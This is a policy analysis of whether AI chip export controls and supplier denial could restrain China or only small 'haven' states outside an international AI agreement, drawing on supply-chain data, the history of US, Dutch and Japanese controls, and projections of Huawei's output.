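# Whether chip supplier controls can restrain a major power outside an AI agreement, or only small states

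## How AI chips are made and how suppliers can refuse them

Developers train and run advanced AI models on specialized chips, often tens of thousands at a time. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan make nearly all of the best chips, or the parts and machines used to produce them, so the governments of those countries can influence who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Many proposals for an international agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would apply the same kind of restriction to states that don't join.

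Supplier denial means that the states and firms that make a technology refuse to sell it, or the means of making it, to a chosen country. A state that has not joined an agreement is a non-party. A haven is a small non-party where developers could do what the agreement forbids its members to do. A major-power holdout is a non-party with a large economy, its own chip factories and its own AI researchers; most of the evidence concerns China. Whether denial can restrain such a holdout, or only havens, depends first on how the chips are made and who can refuse to supply what at each stage.

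Computing power is easier to deny to a buyer than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons, drawn from earlier work. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, suppliers can withhold advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. A published algorithm has none of these properties. But Ansari notes that export controls depend on several abilities they do not provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting diversion through third countries.

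### From design to data center

An AI chip is sold as a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it supply data fast enough to keep it running, and the die and memory sit on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. The American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei designs the leading Chinese ones. By the end of 2025, Nvidia alone accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Designers lay out circuits with specialized software, and its major suppliers include American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys.

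Most designers send their designs to be manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC prints the circuits layer by layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer, which yields many dies. The printing step, lithography, uses light to project a pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. An older generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser patterns. Between rounds of printing, other machines deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers. The main makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

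SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. They make it by stacking memory dies, which is hard to do well, and it is now the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) put memory at about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025.

TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Even when nothing goes wrong, TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. Memory and packaging limited production in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

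The last step is assembling the chips into servers and racks, with networking, power and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work. One of Nvidia's standard racks links 72 chips. Assembly is demanding, but a country that suppliers refuse to serve can learn to do it. Huawei, for example, already sells a system that links 384 of its own chips across 16 racks.

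A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few firms that their refusal is hard to get around. The clearest example is EUV lithography, which has a single supplier. Advanced fabrication, HBM and packaging are also chokepoints, but server assembly is not.

### Four layers of denial

Suppliers can refuse to sell a country finished chips, components, or the machines that make chips. They can also refuse remote access, which is the use of chips in a data center abroad over a network. A determined buyer has a different way around each refusal, and some take much longer than others.

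Finished chips are the simplest thing to refuse. The United States can block sales even of chips made by a Taiwanese company, because its "foreign direct product rule" extends American licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A restricted buyer's quickest response is to buy slightly worse chips. After Washington restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia had versions with a slower link between chips, the A800 and H800, ready for Chinese customers within six months. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

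A refused country also keeps the chips it already has. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100. A complete cutoff could therefore take some years to have its full effect. The country can also smuggle chips in or, if it has its own chip industry, make them.

A country that makes its own chips may still need foreign memory, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Chinese firms anticipated this and stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in that final month. Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so it will have delayed the effect of the controls by about two years. After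 that, a chip designer can wait for domestic HBM or use slower conventional memory, which makes the chip somewhat less useful. Huawei has apparently used conventional memory in one of its 2026 chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about two generations behind the leaders. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and expansion should continue to 2030. A fair guess is that a large substitute supply would take two to five years, though the memory would be inferior.

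Chipmaking machines take the longest to replace. Without EUV, a factory can expose the same layer several times with DUV equipment, a technique called multipatterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, already mass-produces 7-nanometer-class chips this way (the number labels the process generation, and smaller is newer). But each additional exposure slows production and adds cost and risk. Epoch AI thinks Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines probably won't succeed until after 2030. Suppliers can also refuse to sell the parts that go into the machines. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes American policy as moving from chips to chipmaking machines and then to their parts.

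Refusing to sell chipmaking machines does nothing about those already installed, and such refusals have never covered all equipment. American firms sold China $4.2 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Remote access is the quickest way around a ban on finished chips, because the data center already exists and the customer only needs a contract. It was also legal for a long time. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which US officials concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside export control. A Chinese company could therefore rent the use of chips abroad that it could not import. If suppliers close this route, a customer can look for an operator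 beyond their reach or keep its rentals small enough to fall outside the rule. Rented compute is still easier to take back than an exported chip, because a data center can cut off a tenant at short notice.

Suppliers would only need to refuse a haven finished chips and remote access to them, because a country with no chip factories has no use for HBM stacks or lithography machines. A major-power holdout could use both, so suppliers would have to refuse those as well. Refusing HBM and lithography machines requires more governments to act together and takes the longest to have an effect.

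### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, has changed its rules many times. The main steps, for which the Congressional Research Service gives the record up to September 2025, are these:

- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and for equipment to make advanced chips there.
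- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800, and to certain uses anywhere in the world on behalf of companies with headquarters in China.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and more types of machine, and puts 140 more companies and organizations, Chinese or tied to China, on its list of restricted buyers.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. The United States and 18 partners would need no license, most other countries would get a limited allowance of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal.
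- May 2025: the new Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April to August 2025: BIS first requires a license for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, and then approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- January 15, 2026: BIS stops presuming denial for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and starts to judge applications from exporters to China case by case. Under the rule, in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users.
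- November 19, 2026: a new rule takes effect. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to Chinese companies, wherever it stands. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same November rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. The AI Diffusion Rule is somewhat relevant to an AI agreement because it would have rationed chips to most of the world, including possible havens as well as China. Industry and several allied governments objected to it, and it never took full effect. Current policy is stricter than in 2022 on memory, chipmaking machines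 and remote access, but looser on finished chips, since a Chinese buyer may now get a license for the H200, a better chip than the H100 that Washington restricted at the start.

The United States cannot control exports of chipmaking machines alone. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to Chinese customers, as the business site Verdict reported in 2024. It has required licenses for the more advanced DUV machines since September 1, 2023, and it extended the requirement to older models on September 7, 2024. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands stresses that officials decide case by case and that the requirement is not an export ban. A narrower extension followed on April 1, 2025.

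Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023. They cover 23 kinds of equipment, almost half of them for deposition, the laying down of thin films, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). Under the regulations, translated in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the license requirement applies to all destinations, so the controls do not formally single out China.

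### Counting chips

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same rated computing power. A chip with half the H100's rated speed counts as half an H100-equivalent. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which all affect how a chip performs in use. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

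The number of chips that a training run needs follows from a simple formula:

chips needed = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and total FLOP is the number of operations in the whole run. FLOP per second per chip is the chip's rated speed. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles this speed, so comparisons have to use the same precision. Utilization is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips deliver in practice. It is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Seconds is the length of the run.

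The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size needs about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or about 8,000 for a year. These figures assume that an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and that the run achieves 40% of that speed. With chips half as fast, both figures double.

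Suppliers can influence how many chips a country has and how fast those chips are. They have less influence over utilization, which a holdout's engineers can improve, and none over how long the country is willing to wait. The total FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time as training methods improve. The formula covers only a single successful run, but experiments, failed attempts and serving users all use the same stock of chips.

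### What "restrain" can mean

People who say that denying China chips does or doesn't restrain it often mean different things by "restrain". They may mean keeping a state behind the leader, keeping it below a fixed level of capability, or making it join the agreement. Evidence for one of these can be weak evidence for another. Figures on Chinese chip production relative to Nvidia's are mainly relevant to the gap with the leader. The size of the training runs that matter is relevant to the fixed level, and the history of earlier supplier cartels is relevant to all three.

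American policy has mostly aimed to keep the United States ahead of other countries. The January 2026 rule attaches conditions to H200 sales so that the buyer's country does not exceed "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That goal makes sense in a race but fits an agreement less well, because members who limit their own training stop pulling ahead, and a holdout with far fewer chips can then catch up by training for longer.

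An agreement that sets a limit usually needs the fixed level. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A state can be far behind the leader and still cross a level like that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that is still about 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 27 times the number in the 90-day example above. Many of those chips have slow memory and suit training poorly, and most will be used for other work, but the total is still large relative to the fixed level.

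Getting a state to join takes bargaining, in which the harm that denial does to the holdout matters more than its technical effect. China was reportedly pressing Washington in 2025 to relax the controls on HBM, which is some sign that denial hurts it. In the same year, however, its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service. Denial also needs to be paired with an offer to resume supply if the holdout joins. If a holdout expects suppliers to keep refusing it after it signs, denial encourages it to build more factories rather than join.

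## The case that denial stops small states but not large ones

A state that suppliers refuse can build its own chip industry only if it has the engineers, the money and the market. Some people conclude that denial works against small states and not against large ones. In steps, the argument is:

1. A state with no chip industry has to import AI chips or rent them abroad.
2. The few suppliers can refuse it.
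3. A large economy can build substitutes for whatever suppliers refuse to sell it.
4. So denial stops the state with no chip industry, but only delays the large economy.

"Small" here is shorthand for states that have to import advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates can afford almost any number of chips but makes no advanced ones. Russia is a major military power, but its dependence on imports is closer to that of the Emirates than to China's.

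Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues in detail for the first two premises, but thinks that a home-grown substitute for the existing supply chain is years if not decades away. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, focuses mainly on deregulation, but argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a lead, which gives some support to the third premise.

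### Why small states are easy to refuse

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell state-of-the-art AI chips in large numbers only to countries that follow the safeguards of an international AI agency. Other countries could start buying once they complied. One target is a state that sets itself up as a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Belfield expects suppliers to refuse to sell to such a state out of self-interest. They would have put burdensome rules on their own developers, and they would not want to equip a competitor that ignored those rules or be exposed to the unsafe systems it might produce.

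A refusal to sell AI chips is also fairly easy to organize. Belfield counts five supplier countries, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so suppliers could go on selling a haven its phones and ordinary servers. The haven could not realistically respond by building its own chip industry, because the existing one took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and the chipmaking machines would have to come from the same suppliers.

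*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, though members could end that too.

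### What a haven would have to buy

The cap greatly affects what denial has to achieve. Suppose a haven plans a 100-day training run on H100s, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

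| | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 29,000 | 290 |
| Eight-chip servers | 3,600 | 36 |
| Price of the chips | $900 million | $9 million |
| Power | 40 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| Spare chips for the run, if 5% fail in a year | 400 | 4 |

The power figures assume 700 watts for each chip and the same again for the rest of the server, networking and cooling.

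A haven could hardly hide the larger purchase. Nvidia and the companies that assemble its servers would notice an order of 3,600 machines, and the site would use as much electricity as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

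The smaller purchase could probably stay hidden. Thirty-six servers would fit in one shipping container and draw 0.4 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Several front companies could split the order. A haven willing to train for a year could also use only about 80 chips, a number in the range that Scher and colleagues consider hardest to find. Their plan for finding small clusters relies on domestic authorities to require owners to report chips and to investigate smuggling, but a haven's authorities would oppose the search.

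Better engineering lowers the chip counts further. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the two runs need about 11,600 and 116 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP is modest by current standards, but DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from the end of 2024, took only about 3 × 10^24. On the table's assumptions, a haven could match that amount of compute with 870 chips costing about $27 million.

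Staff may be harder to find than chips for a run of this size. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A haven would have to attract some of them from abroad, though a few dozen might be enough for the smaller run. Members could forbid their citizens to help, as the draft agreement does, but people are harder to stop at a border than servers.

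Spare parts are a problem mainly for larger clusters. Chips fail routinely in long training runs, and cloud companies advertise how fast they recover from these failures. A haven cut off from suppliers would have to buy spares in advance or take them from working machines, which is easy with four chips but awkward with 400.

Chips also become outdated quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, new chips are about seven times as fast after four years. Belfield relies on this when he says that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, since a country that cannot keep buying falls behind.

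A country left with older chips falls behind the leader, but it can still build more capable models over time. An old H100 does as many operations per second as it did when new, while the number needed to reach a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take 290 in a little over four years. Their draft agreement bans the research that produces these gains, but the ban would not apply to countries outside the agreement.

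So denial looks strong against a haven that wants to train at 10^26 FLOP and weak against one that wants to train at 10^24. An agreement that caps training at 10^24 FLOP would have to rely more on intelligence work and sanctions, even against very small states.

### Delivered chips and downloaded models

Suppliers are already delivering large numbers of chips to states with no chip industry, and those states would keep them if sales stopped. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized chip sales to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). In September 2026, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center that will use Nvidia technology. If all that money went on chips at the 2025 price, it would buy about 32,000 H100s, slightly more than the larger run in the table needs. Some of the money will go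 on other things, but newer chips give more computing power per dollar.

Belfield describes remote enforcement as one possible remedy. Each chip would carry a small extra processor that needs a certificate regularly renewed by another party, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate lapsed. Suppliers could then disable chips they had already delivered. But today's chips lack this processor, and Scher and colleagues think that on-chip controls good enough to withstand a competent state are probably two to five years away. Until then, members would have to restrict deliveries before an agreement begins, or accept that some non-parties will start with a usable stock of chips.

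Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a bigger problem for denial. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had open weights. A haven can start from one of these and skip the expensive part of training. The draft agreement caps further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP, on the premise that nobody can stop people using them. On the assumptions above, reaching that cap takes 29 chips, worth about $900,000, running for 100 days.

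Defenders of denial can reply that a haven gets only the models others have already released, and that it still needs chips to run many copies or serve many users. But the first point limits havens only if the releases stop. A large country with strong developers that stayed outside the agreement could keep publishing new models for havens to download.

### Huawei as a second supplier

A major power outside the agreement could also sell its own chips to havens. Huawei has been trying to export its Ascend AI chips since 2025, so far with little success.

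In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better 910C, and it completed no deal. In August 2026 it tried again in Egypt, bidding to build government data centers with 2,008 chips, including 1,408 top-end Ascend 950-series chips for training. The US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Cairo, Egypt announced its Nvidia-based data center, so Huawei seems to have lost at least the largest project.

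Malaysia may turn out differently. In September its government was leaning toward Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project, despite American opposition, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* calls this the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. But Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) notes that the government was still evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C and had announced no decision, and that the number of chips was unclear. Huawei is also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to its regional cloud chief in Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud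 chief says* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, two months after the domestic launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The company says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. It is unclear how much capacity foreign customers will get. But a haven that rents from Huawei does not need chips shipped to it, and Washington has little practical leverage over a Chinese company that rents out Chinese chips.

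The amounts on offer so far are small. Stan puts the whole Egyptian bid at the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Each is at least twice as fast as an H100, so a reasonable guess for the bid is 500 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. One sale of that size would be enough for the 10^24 run in the table, but the 10^26 run would take dozens.

Huawei could supply enough chips for dozens of such runs. The larger run's 29,000 chips equal about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The main obstacle is probably demand in China, where developers are short of chips, but this should ease if production grows.

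The argument's third premise undermines its second. If a large economy can build substitute chips, it will eventually have some to sell, and small states that the original suppliers refuse can buy them. Denial would then stop small states only while the large economy was short of chips or chose not to export them.

A major power outside the agreement might choose not to sell chips to small states. It could still dislike unregulated frontier AI in a small state that it doesn't control. But it would gain money and influence by selling. *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis in Egypt Independent, suggests that many countries may find China's offer on AI more compelling than America's. American policy may also be helping Huawei find customers, since the November 2026 license rule covers Malaysia and Brazil, and Huawei is looking for buyers in both countries' regions.

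Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by making China a founding member, with the same veto as the United States. Members would then control nearly all the world's chips, and a haven would have nowhere else to get them. The claim that denial stops small states is much more likely to hold under that kind of agreement than under one that China refuses to join.

### Why a large economy might get around denial

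People who think denial fails against China usually start with scale. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything, and only a large market can repay that. China has such a market, and denial leaves more of it to Chinese firms, because customers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy from someone else. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and the US and Chinese governments have both obstructed Nvidia's sales there, so it is better evidence of Huawei's market share than of how many chips China can make. Still, those sales pay for the next generation of chips. Huawei plans to start selling the Ascend 960 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

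A large state can make up for slower substitute chips by using more of them. If a holdout's chips were a third as fast as an H100, the 10^26 run would take about 87,000 of them instead of 29,000 H100s. That would waste a lot of money and electricity, but a large economy could supply both. Huawei already takes this approach to some extent. According to The Straits Times, its chips trail Nvidia's best, and it is narrowing the gap with large linked clusters and its own memory.

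A haven also has to recruit foreign talent, while China trains its own chip engineers and AI researchers in large numbers. Their task is easier than that of the technology's inventors, because they know which approaches worked.

The holdout's government can also pay for years of losses. Belfield points out that several firms in the supply chain have kept near-monopolies and high profits despite attempts to compete with them, which suggests that the barriers to entry are very high. The reply is that those competitors were mostly companies, which give up when they see no profit. A government that can't buy a chipmaking machine at any price has a stronger reason to continue. This seems right, but a stronger reason to continue doesn't make the engineering easier.

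Finally, technology tends to spread, and defenders of this view often cite the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one. For AI, Abiri cites Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that denial had not kept Chinese developers far behind by early 2025, but weaker evidence that China can replace foreign chips. Abiri's explanation is that AI is a form of dual-use software, and software is much easier to copy than a lithography machine. If capabilities spread mainly as software, they will also reach small states, and the difference between large and small states matters less than the argument assumes.

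How much the conclusion matters depends on how long the delay is compared with the agreement. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and denial would stop working partway through such a halt if a holdout built its own supply chain in ten years. The same delay could meet most of the needs of an agreement meant to cover a few dangerous years. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still want to deny chips to China.

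## The case that denial can hold back China, or at least buy time

Some people who want to deny chips to China think denial can keep it far behind for as long as it matters. Others expect China to build its own supply chain eventually, but think the delay is worth having.

American policy began with the more ambitious aim of holding China back. Three weeks before the first chip controls, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the old "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors.

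### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

Many of the numbers behind that aim come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025. McGuire, who had worked on the controls in the Biden White House, used Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans to compare how much computing power each would produce per year. The table shows his generous case for Huawei, which assumes twice as many chips as his main case.

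| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chip count as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Average Nvidia chip compared with average Huawei chip | 4 times as powerful | 7 times | 20 times |

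The last row follows from the two rows above it, and it is rough because it uses rounded percentages.

Huawei's output grows in this projection, and its chip count grows faster than Nvidia's, but its share of computing power falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire assumes that Nvidia introduces a better chip every year, which makes up 20% of its production in the first year and 80% in the second. Huawei depends on SMIC's 7-nanometer process, and its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, have less rated processing power than the older 910C. If Huawei's average chip stayed as powerful relative to Nvidia's as it was in 2025, Huawei's share would rise to about 11% by 2027. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

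The assumption for 2025 is less generous than it looks. McGuire describes it as double the highest public estimates, but three months earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), had forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for that year. For 2026, however, it forecast fewer than a million unless Huawei obtained more foreign memory, so McGuire's two million does look generous.

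Other estimates, including Epoch AI's, are similar or lower. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, said China can make 1% to 3% as much as the "Western, democratic ecosystem", according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. All these figures are tiny, though they have different denominators.

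Most of what McGuire leaves out would make the gap larger. He compares rated speeds, but DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. He also leaves out Google, whose 2025 chips he estimates have about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

The projection also leaves out foreign supply, so it understates the computing power China could have. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls, and McGuire thinks most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips may have come from them. He also estimates that three million H200s, sold legally in 2026, would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The projection is therefore good evidence about what Chinese factories can do under controls, but weaker evidence about how much compute Chinese developers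 will have.

### Why a copier might never catch up

McGuire and others think Huawei's share is falling for reasons that will last. They argue that the chips Huawei has to match keep improving, that the effects of supply chokepoints compound, and that demand for compute keeps growing.

A Chinese factory could fully reproduce a foreign chip and still be several years behind, because foreign chips improve every year. Nvidia's last chip on a 7-nanometer process was the A100, from 2020. Huawei does not plan to sell a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, and the H200 was a previous-generation chip by 2025.

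A country copying the chip supply chain also has to replace every input it is denied. Each Huawei 910C needs a logic die package and about eight stacks of HBM, so the scarcer input limits the number of finished chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all its logic dies. They expected CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, to produce about two million stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. On those estimates, expanding the logic factories would not have increased the number of finished chips. Slower chips reduce total computing power further. A country with a tenth as many chips as its rival, each a fifth as fast, has 2% of its rival's computing power.

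This also means that output can jump when the scarcest input becomes available. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its capacity once it converts its production lines, and they want sanctions to slow the conversion. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that favors strict controls, says Congress should concentrate on logic chips instead. It describes memory and packaging as hard problems on which China is making progress and Washington has "limited direct leverage". The disagreement is somewhat of a problem for the argument, since suppliers would have to know which input to restrict, and the answer may change from year to year.

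The third part of the case is that demand for computing power is growing faster than Huawei's chip output. McGuire says that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold each year since 2018. At that rate it grows almost 18-fold in two years, while Huawei's chip count in the generous case grows fivefold. A frontier run would then take at least 3.5 times as large a share of Huawei's annual output in 2027 as in 2025. In Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast debate, McGuire says that the controls "get more punishing over time". He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute at home to complete a frontier run in any reasonable time, unless others supply it.

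This is how he explains DeepSeek, whose strong models in early 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed. A developer could still make a good model with relatively few chips, but he expects that to become harder. Dario Amodei gives a related explanation in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. He says that when a new method halves the cost of training a given model, companies spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. Efficient methods therefore help both sides, and the side with more chips gets more out of them.

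A lead in chips may also produce a lead in methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that researchers with more compute can run more experiments and so find more efficient ways to train models. If AI systems take over more of this research, the advantage grows. Amodei raises the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap with American models "might even be widening". Executives who want permission to import chips have a reason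 to complain, but they also have a reason not to tell customers that they are falling behind. Their statements are fairly strong evidence that denial hurts Chinese developers, but they don't establish how far behind it keeps them.

Under an agreement that capped training, China would be chasing a fixed target, and only the chokepoints would hold it back as before. McGuire himself worries about what happens "in an absolute sense" as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, perhaps until a small model on a home computer has them. He says nobody has a good answer to this yet.

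### Why older cases might not transfer

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) dispute the general rule that technology usually spreads, which is a reason to expect China to get advanced chip technology eventually. They argue that military technology has become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but when they wrote, China was struggling to match American jet fighters. Copying or stealing plans does not give a country the experience and suppliers it needs to make the whole system work. Advanced chips fit this description well, because making them takes thousands of steps and very specialized machines.

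The argument rests on only two examples, and Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated it in *Correspondence*, in the same journal. The argument also concerns how hard it is to match the state of the art, so it is more useful for predicting that a country will lag than that it will never reach a given level. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, did not have to match the newest American one to change what the Soviet Union could do.

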